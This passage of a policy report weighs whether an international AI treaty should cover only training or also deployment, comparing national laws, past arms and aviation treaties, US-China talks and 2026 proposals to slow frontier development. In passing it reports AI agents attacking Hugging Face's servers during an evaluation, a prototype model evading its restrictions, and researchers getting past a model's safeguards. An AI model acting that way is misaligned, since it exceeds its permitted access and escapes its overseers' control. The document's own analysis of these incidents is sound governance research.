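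The distinction between a model's behaviour and its abilities is sound, because OpenAI did not choose how much damage its agents would do. The forecast is less certain because it depends on abilities growing faster than defences and on developers repeating their mistakes, and both companies have since tightened their tests. Amodei also has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt. Even the damage he describes is around a hundredth of the $50 trillion in the example, so it would not by itself justify the figures in the table's lower rows.

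Near misses are most useful when investigators can establish how close they came to causing harm. In aviation, engineers know roughly how many faults must coincide to cause a crash, so they can estimate the danger from faults that occur separately. AI has no comparable model of how accidents happen. AISI can say that a maintainer stopped the malicious code, but nobody knows how often a maintainer would have let it through, or how far the damage would then have spread.

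### Which catastrophes a training regime would prevent

The table was based on the assumption that controlling training would halve the chance of catastrophe. Whether that is too optimistic depends on how a catastrophe would begin and what the international body could do.

A training regime would help most if the danger came from a new model that its developer could not control. An agency that had to approve each large run could refuse one, or stop it when the model began to evade restrictions, as OpenAI's prototype did in May. The agency would need staff who understood what they were seeing. Amodei wants every frontier company to host outside evaluators, as Anthropic plans to, and to let them examine its training process as well as its finished models. An agency that only received notice of large runs would prevent much less.

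The regime would also have to cover testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no rule on training compute would have applied. A treaty that defined training as the adjustment of weights would have treated the model as finished. Covering evaluations would add little to the inspectors' work, because the companies that train the models also run the evaluations, often on the same chips. It would reduce this kind of danger more than lowering the compute threshold would.

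A cap or long delays could also reduce the risk indirectly, by giving defenders more time to fix flaws. A duty to report training runs would not give them that time, since companies can report runs without slowing down.

A training-only regime could miss the misuse of a model that inspectors have already approved. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic disable its newest models, as PBS reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon's chief executive had told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5. Inspectors at the training stage could not have found this flaw if the developer added those safeguards later, and even a thorough test would have missed a technique that nobody had yet discovered. The government was able to reduce the risk because it had the power to withdraw a model after its release.

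An agency could refuse to approve any model that would be catastrophic without its safeguards. That would protect against misuse, theft and publication, and it is the best answer a training-only regime has to this part of the objection. But it would be far stricter than the rules most governments have considered. Many of the abilities that help an attacker also help a defender, and OpenAI has already released a model that it rates at its own Critical level for hacking. If the agency approved such models because of their safeguards, a training-only regime would leave it relying on each national government to enforce them.

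The regime would mostly miss three other sources of catastrophe. A specialised system for designing pathogens could take too little compute to train to reach the threshold. A government could use an approved model to attack another country. Existing models will remain as dangerous as they are now. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available, which only a cap on developers everywhere could slow.

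## Whether national law can manage harm that crosses borders

If a treaty covers only training, each government has to protect its people from models that other governments have allowed companies to release. This is not a serious problem for many uses of AI, because the people harmed by a bad regulatory decision live under the government that made it. Other uses cause harm abroad, and the affected country's own laws may do little about it.

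### Four reasons to cooperate

International cooperation is slow and expensive, so Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, looked for a way to decide which issues need it. They use four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, lists the same four problems:

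- Cross-border externalities, where one country's decisions cause harm in another.
- Regulatory arbitrage, where a company avoids strict rules by moving to a country with looser ones.
- Uneven capacity, where some governments lack the expertise or staff to regulate well.
- A lack of interoperability, where incompatible national standards divide markets or make safety measures less effective.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas. The last column of the table adds the stage that each area mainly concerns.

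| Policy area | Benefit of international action | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that supply compute | Strong | Both |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Both |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Both |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | Mostly deployment |
| Content provenance (showing where an image or text came from) | Strong | Deployment |
| Data provenance (recording where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Training |
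| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | Both |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Both |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Both |

These ratings don't match the division between training and deployment. A treaty covering all of training and none of deployment would include data provenance, where states have less to gain from cooperating, and leave out content provenance and most incident monitoring, where they have a lot to gain. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a partner institute's summary of the work, suggests handling the lower-rated areas nationally or with less international involvement.

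A training treaty may need states to cooperate on tracking chips even if few would otherwise bother, because inspectors can't enforce a cap without knowing where the chips are. The four factors cover only states' reasons for wanting to cooperate on an issue, so the low rating for chip distribution is weaker evidence against a treaty than it may seem. The factors also leave out severity. Incompatible paperwork for medical software and the release of a model that can design pathogens are both cross-border problems, so governments have to judge separately which deserves a treaty.

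### Three deployments compared

The four factors give very different answers for three uses of AI that a training-only regime would treat alike.

| | Diagnosis tool in a hospital | Chatbot's political answers | Capable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in other countries | Low | Usually low | High |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Low | Moderate | High |
| Uneven capacity | High | Moderate | High |
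| Need for compatible rules | High | Low | High |

A hospital that uses a faulty diagnosis tool mainly harms its own patients, and the national medical regulator can make it stop. The developer gains little by moving abroad, because it needs approval wherever it sells. But a small country may have nobody able to test the tool. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for common technical standards, says that one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so developers repeat assessments.

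Shared standards and technical help would deal with both problems, and countries could agree to accept one another's approvals. None of this requires an international body with power over hospitals. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that AI governance will develop through overlapping networks of this kind, much as the governance of food safety and finance has. It notes that no central body has the authority or capacity to coordinate it all.

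The case for national law is even stronger for political answers. Governments disagree about what a chatbot should tell people about a disputed border, a religion or the ruling party, and a common rule would have to favor some views over others. A government may struggle to enforce its own preference because companies often supply chatbots from abroad, but that is no reason for other countries to adopt it. Harm across borders becomes serious when a foreign state secretly uses a model to deceive voters. In that case, a rule against covert influence would help more than a rule about which political answers a model may give.

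With open-weight models, national law fails at the most important moment, the release. Suppose a company in one country legally publishes the weights of a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and somebody in a second country uses it against a hospital in a third. The third country had no chance to refuse the release. It can prosecute the attacker if it can find them, but its police will probably need evidence from abroad. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of standard procedures for cross-border enforcement among the gaps in current arrangements.

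Protection against such a release is only as good as the most permissive country that can make one. As an illustration, suppose that each government whose developers could build the model has a 95% chance of stopping its publication, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them stop it would be

two countries: 0.95^2 ≈ 90%

twenty countries: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the world is still fairly close to the two-country case at the frontier. An agreement between those two governments about publishing model weights could achieve a good deal now, but it would achieve less as more countries became able to build models with the same abilities.

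### What European law covers

The law firm Cooley explains that the European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots must now tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry labels.

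The heaviest duties on deployment, which apply to "high-risk" systems, have not started. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts systems used in employment, education, policing and border management among these. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

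The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the lack of readiness to delays in the technical standards that would show companies how to comply and in the national arrangements for checking compliance. Twenty-seven fairly rich countries with a common legislature could not get ready on time, which suggests that uneven capacity is a problem well beyond the poorest states.

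The Digital Omnibus also banned nudification apps, which generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

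This is a rule about deployment, but it affects how developers train their models. A developer may still build a model that can make such images, but must not put it on the market if that is the model's purpose. The same ban applies if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get the images without significant technical changes and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation suggests precautions such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. After release, developers must also correct misuse that comes to light, as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system, including whether they released it as open source. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the banned material.

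The EU also has the nearest existing example of a division between central and national authority over AI. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office supervises most products that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other companies that use AI, along with certain specialised sectors. But the Commission's authority over a model continues after its release, and all the member states apply the same basic rules to deployment. The EU has therefore divided enforcement without leaving each country to decide which uses of AI are acceptable.

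### American, Chinese and South Korean law

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 Lehane was still asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants the states to adopt common safeguards that could later become national law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Older federal and state laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and medical devices, still apply to most uses of AI.

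The new state laws deal mainly with developers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. They must also give California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, a stage that most product laws don't cover. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar transparency duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

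China's main rules on chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The authorities can block foreign services that break the rules. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt, so the measures don't cover internal deployment.

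In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Export control is one of the few powers a government can use before a model leaves its territory. Under the Chinese draft, its controls would be lightest on open models, which are the hardest for other countries to control later.

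South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the act sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. It also puts safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. The act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in the country. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

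All of these governments regulate developers as well as deployment, although China's measures apply only to developers that serve the public. The EU, California and South Korea use training compute to decide which models need extra attention. None of them requires companies to get approval before starting a large training run. A treaty that required approval would fill a gap in national law, whereas one that required only reporting would partly duplicate what developers already tell governments.

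### In defence of national variety

Some differences between these laws reflect disagreements that no treaty could settle. A rule on political speech that satisfied both France and China would have to be very vague or very restrictive. T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes that advised the G20 in 2024, argued that regulatory diversity isn't harmful in itself. It warned that harmonised rules could benefit multinational companies while infringing on national choices. *Position*, which favours common standards, concedes that such standards could also strengthen large companies if smaller ones couldn't afford to comply.

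National authorities also know more about the settings where people use AI. A medical regulator understands how doctors read scans and which mistakes they are likely to catch. An international agency would struggle to match that knowledge, as Michael Veale argues.

Separate national laws let governments experiment, and limit the damage when an experiment fails. The EU found that its rules for high-risk AI were unworkable on the original schedule and changed them. Its parliament backed a ban on nudification apps in March 2026, and the ban was in force by December. A hundred treaty members could hardly have acted so fast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced experimentation, long negotiations and lost sovereignty as drawbacks of international coordination.

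But governments learn from experiments only if the results are comparable. The same report finds it too early to say how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California have affected risk. If countries count incidents differently, or don't count them at all, nobody will be able to tell which law works best. People who value national experiments therefore have a good reason to want shared incident monitoring, even though it means an international rule about deployment.

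### Weak regulators and foreign suppliers

Differences between national laws do the most harm where a regulator is weak or the supplier is out of its reach. A foreign product can change quickly. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes how regulators investigated Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, for generating sexualised deepfakes, often of women and children, after an update to its image-editing tools opened a loophole. A government that had approved the earlier version would have had to notice the update, test it and persuade a company on another continent to fix it. A regulator with a handful of staff could not do this for every service its citizens use.

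One country's weak regulator can also fail people elsewhere. Under the EU's privacy law, a company answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, which for many large technology companies is Ireland. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that these companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. If they are right, identical rules in 27 countries were not enough, because a single lax regulator could undermine them all. The AI Office's central powers reduce this danger for general-purpose models, though they also give companies more reason to try to influence it.

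United Nations University warns that gaps between national rules could set off a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract companies. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's order of January 2025, which reversed several AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move to the United States. However, their examples mostly involve companies keeping products out of strict countries. Google and Meta left China instead of complying with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe. These cases are better evidence that strict countries lose access to products than that developers relocate. Moving is hard for a frontier developer, which needs huge data centres and scarce staff, but much easier for a small company that sells nudification apps.

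Governments can respond to evasion by applying their laws to conduct abroad, but this can fragment the market. *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit the loosest rules if countries tolerate evasion, but they have to build separate products or abandon some markets if every country insists on its own rules. Lancieri and colleagues think differing rules work well when compliance is cheap, which they call "benign fragmentation". They expect governments to guard their independence most closely over things like computing infrastructure and training data. This counts against a training-only regime, whose supporters hope that states will find training the easiest part of AI to regulate jointly.

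### What a country without frontier developers can do

Most governments will never have a frontier training run to inspect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only about an eighth of the notable models of 2024 came from outside the United States and China. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a panel of experts concluded that a British law on frontier AI must have an international scope, because developers are scattered around the world and models cross borders easily.

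The main power such a country has is control of its own market. It can make companies meet conditions before they sell to its people, and a company can comply, evade the rule or leave. Its choice depends largely on money. Suppose that a developer makes $20 million a year in a small country, which then demands an independent safety audit that costs $50 million a year. The developer would do better to leave. If ten such countries required the same audit and accepted one another's results, leaving would cost it

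10 × $20 million = $200 million a year

and it would do better to pay for the audit. Ten different audits at $50 million each would cost $500 million, and it would leave again. Small countries therefore gain bargaining power by adopting the same rules, and lose it by each writing their own. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that developers may be unwilling to supply countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. Certification of countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, would organise this kind of pressure on a much larger scale.

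Penalties have to be large enough to make evasion a bad bet. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the top European fine would be $3.5 billion, so even a 2% chance of paying it would be worth avoiding:

0.02 × $3.5 billion = $70 million

South Korea's maximum fine would not affect such a company's decision even if the company were certain to pay it. The Korean government has to rely on the company's wish to keep its reputation and customers.

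A large market's rules sometimes become global standards, which scholars call the Brussels effect. After the EU required a common charger for phones, Apple switched to it everywhere because making two versions would have cost more. ITIF argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that European rules spread more through economic power than through agreement with the values behind them. Poorer countries may end up with laws designed for other economies.

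Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have this effect soon. Whether a rule has it probably depends on what the rule covers. A company can easily give a chatbot different political instructions in each country, so one government's rule about answers need not affect people elsewhere. Training and testing a separate frontier model for each market is harder, so if a large market required better tests for dangerous abilities, people in other countries would benefit from the results. A country that controls only deployment can therefore influence how foreign companies develop their models.

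Control over market access gives a government influence only over developers that want to sell something there. A group that gives away its weights for free has no local revenue to lose. The government can tell local businesses and hosting sites not to offer the model, but people can still download it from abroad. Market access also gives a government little influence over internal deployment, which involves no sale. A government could require developers to report internal incidents as a condition of selling any other product. That might work with OpenAI or Google, which want customers everywhere, but it would not affect a military laboratory that sells to no one.

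## What states have put under international control, and what they may accept for AI

A government with no power over a foreign developer has to persuade that developer's own government to act. Treaties on nuclear power, chemical weapons and civil aviation show what states have agreed to for other dangerous technologies. Each treaty divides authority differently between international bodies and national governments.

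### Nuclear material and nuclear reactors

The nuclear system looks most like a training-only regime, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency took it as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Article III limits these checks, known as safeguards, to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that promise. Inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium and have no authority over reactor safety.

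Safeguards work like an audit. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its material, inspectors take their own measurements, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Measurement alone can't achieve this at a large plant. If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements had an error of 1%, the uncertainty would be

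0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities. Inspectors of AI data centres would face much the same problem, since a small unexplained share of a large company's chip time could hide a violation.

For decades, reactor safety remained almost entirely a national matter. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. That September, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify other countries of any accident whose radiation could significantly affect them.

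The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its preamble still places responsibility for safety on the state that has jurisdiction over a plant, but members accept several duties about how they carry out that responsibility:

- They must license civil nuclear power plants, inspect them and enforce the conditions of the licence.
- They must keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.
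- They must consult neighbouring countries that a new plant is likely to affect.
- They must report regularly on their own performance and answer questions from other members.

The convention provides no inspectors and no penalties. Members should close plants that they can't make safe, but they may consider their energy needs when choosing the date. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to require that new plants be able to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land. At a conference in February 2015, the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

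Supporters of a training-only regime can fairly say that states have accepted much stricter international checks on nuclear material than on how reactors are run, and that this arrangement has lasted. But one accident with effects abroad convinced governments that purely national control of reactors was not enough.

The comparison with AI fails in two important ways. Nobody can copy plutonium, so inspectors can keep track of all of it, whereas a model's weights can be in a thousand places an hour after their release. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires safeguards only in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are exempt, although all five have volunteered some facilities for inspection. A treaty on AI training would have to start with the United States and China, which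 have the most powerful systems and the most secrets to protect.

### Chemical weapons

States agreed to ban the use of chemical weapons long before they agreed to ban their production. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let governments go on making and storing it, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The first article of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons.

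Because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks, for example, may keep chlorine to treat water, but keeping it to make a bomb is illegal. The convention also lists the chemicals of most concern, and companies that handle more than set amounts of them must declare their work and may be inspected.

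Member states enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly through national law. Article VII requires each member to make the prohibited acts a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. The convention therefore covers chemical weapons from development to use without an international police force. Governments also kept some domestic powers, such as letting police use tear gas on rioters, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

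The Chemical Weapons Convention's enforcement record is mixed. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The ban on use was valuable here because an attack leaves victims, bomb fragments and contaminated soil that investigators can examine, even if the attacker has hidden its stocks from inspectors.

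An attack that uses AI may leave no such evidence. Investigators can study malicious code without learning whether a model wrote it, or which one. Defining a weapon by its purpose also works poorly for general models. Such a definition could support a ban on systems built to design pathogens, but a general model's weights can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Many armies had also come to doubt that poison gas was worth having, while no major government thinks that about AI.

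### Civil aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 begins by recognising each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, then sets up a system of common rules. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. National authorities apply these standards when they license pilots, certify aircraft and supervise airlines. A government that can't comply with a standard may depart from it, but must tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO has audited national regulators since 1999.

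Most of these standards concern operation, including maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation. States have accepted them because they gain an immediate benefit. Under Article 33, a member must recognise another's certificates if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum, and without that recognition a country's airlines could not fly abroad. The AI certification system that Trager and colleagues propose depends on a similar incentive.

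The incentive to meet international aviation standards works because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the country where it lands can turn it away. A group that publishes model weights needs no such permission from the countries where its model is used. AI regulators also lack tests as dependable as those aviation regulators inherited for checking whether a wing will hold. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, so the convention offers no precedent for supervising a defence ministry's models.

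Of these agreements, only the chemical convention places equal limits on the armed forces of every member, including the strongest.

### Europe's convention on AI

One treaty already covers AI's whole life cycle. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. The first ten signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

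The convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI could threaten them. Governments must assess risks, make it possible to identify AI-generated content, and protect personal data. Under Article 16, each government is to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no compute threshold and creates no inspectorate. The R Street Institute notes that members can implement its privacy safeguards through their existing laws. That makes the treaty easy to adapt, but it may achieve little in a country such as the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

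Article 3 exempts national defence from the convention and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run would therefore usually fall outside the convention until the developer made the model available. Public authorities must follow the convention's rules, but members can choose how to deal with risks from private companies.

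The resulting treaty is nearly the reverse of a training-only regime. Governments accepted common principles on the use of AI and kept most development out of the treaty. This is modest evidence about what they would accept in a stricter agreement, because the principles are so general that signing committed them to little.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese about American restrictions. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the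 Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, called the nuclear affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Washington summit in September 2026. Their governments agreed to regularly discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. For example, the Hugging Face break-in involved an American company's models and an American company's servers, and nothing published so far indicates whether Washington would have had to report it to Beijing.

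The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, calls it AI.

The leaders sounded further apart on limits to development. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China's position was the same, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That week he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xi said that the development of AI must always remain under human control. His statement is more favourable to regulation, but it does not commit China to any particular limit.

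The dialogue began in November, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two quite different versions of this promise. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which could allow an autonomous system to carry out a small strike. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

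According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi urged joint efforts to prevent AI security risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders the same day, Trump opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology. Reports differ on how he described the regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the word as "robust", which would include strict domestic rules. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives it as "globalist", which fits his speech to the United Nations better.

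Everything the United States and China have announced concerns how people use AI or how governments warn each other when something goes wrong, and none of it limits training. Researchers who want the dialogue to succeed mostly recommend similar measures. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices and would keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda.

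These understandings are weak evidence that states would accept binding rules on deployment, because nobody can check compliance and breaking them carries no penalty. They do show which subjects the two governments were willing to discuss first.

### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

Employees of frontier AI developers have asked for much more. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't specify what a slowdown should restrict. More detailed plans have come from Dario Amodei, OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

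In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Among OpenAI's leaders, Jakub Pachocki wants rival developers to adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that Anthropic disputes. Chris Lehane wants mandatory safety requirements in American law, and Sam Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers governments options to adopt in stages.

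| | Amodei | OpenAI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Risk assessment before each frontier run, which the government could block | Shared limits among developers | A temporary pause on improving models, then limits on compute |
| Research | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | No separate limit | Possibly a rule that only models at least nine months old may automate research |
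| Internal deployment | Risk assessment, with government power to block | A duty to warn organisations whose security a model breaches | The same limits on compute and research |
| Release | Mandatory testing, with government power to block | National safety requirements | At least 70% of compute must serve outside users |
| International part | Coordination with China as the third step | Incident reporting | Domestic limits first, then an international agreement as early as possible |

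None of these plans stops at training. The AI Futures Project comes closest to leaving deployment alone, because it would push companies towards serving customers and away from building better models. Its second option would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside users and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That would leave

100% − 70% − 25% = 5%

for everything else, including training new models and secret research. Anthropic, which spent less than a third of its compute on customers in the first half of 2026, would have to more than double that share.

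The plan is permissive about ordinary use but very strict about a company's internal use of its own models. Under the third option, for example, a company could sell a new model to the public months before its own researchers could use it to automate their work. A treaty that covered only training and defined deployment as everything after it would leave out the limit on internal use, which is the most important rule.

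In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time different restrictions would gain. The AI Futures Project's model predicts when AI will match the best human researchers and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

| Restriction | Delay to AI that matches the best AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
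|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with AI research | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, a six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the waiting periods would apply to every new model rather than a single run. A permanent cap on training would also slow progress far more than a short delay. The estimates are uncertain and come from an organisation that wants a slowdown, but they suggest that governments could slow progress considerably through rules on internal deployment, which a narrow training treaty would not contain.

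The international parts of these plans are the least developed. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

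Some of the domestic options would be hard to turn into a treaty. The last option in the plan by Lifland and colleagues sets a maximum level of risk, and their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would impose a risk of

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Two rival governments would have to agree on an acceptable number and then trust each other's assessors to estimate the actual one. Counting the compute that goes to customers is much easier, though inspectors would need access to the company's records.

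Critics also question who should set the limits. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. The institute wants a body with wider membership to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, which would give an international authority some control over deployment.

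### Which limits are harder to concede

For the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, the evidence suggests that training is more politically sensitive than deployment, although supporters of a training-only regime usually assume the opposite. Trump has told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that both governments' belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A limit on training restricts the source of that competitive strength, while a promise to keep a human involved in major military operations restricts only one use of it.

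An equal cap would also require the leading country to give up more than its rival. Suppose the leader can train a model with 10^27 FLOP and the rival can use 10^26. A cap of 10^25 would cut the leader's maximum by a factor of 100 and the rival's by a factor of 10, eliminating the leader's advantage. Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and warns democracies not to squander their lead in it. Officials who share that view would see an equal cap as a concession to China.

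Unequal caps would also give states with lower limits a reason to object. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty at the end of 1936. China would have similar reasons to reject a cap that made its disadvantage permanent.

The dispute over chips shows how little the United States and China want to give up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Roytburg, looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The disagreement was still unresolved after Trump and Xi met, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A training treaty would require both countries to let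 inspectors count these chips.

Countries without frontier developers have their own doubts about training limits. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI more widely. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A government that hopes to build its own models could see a cap on training as a way for the leading countries to keep others out.

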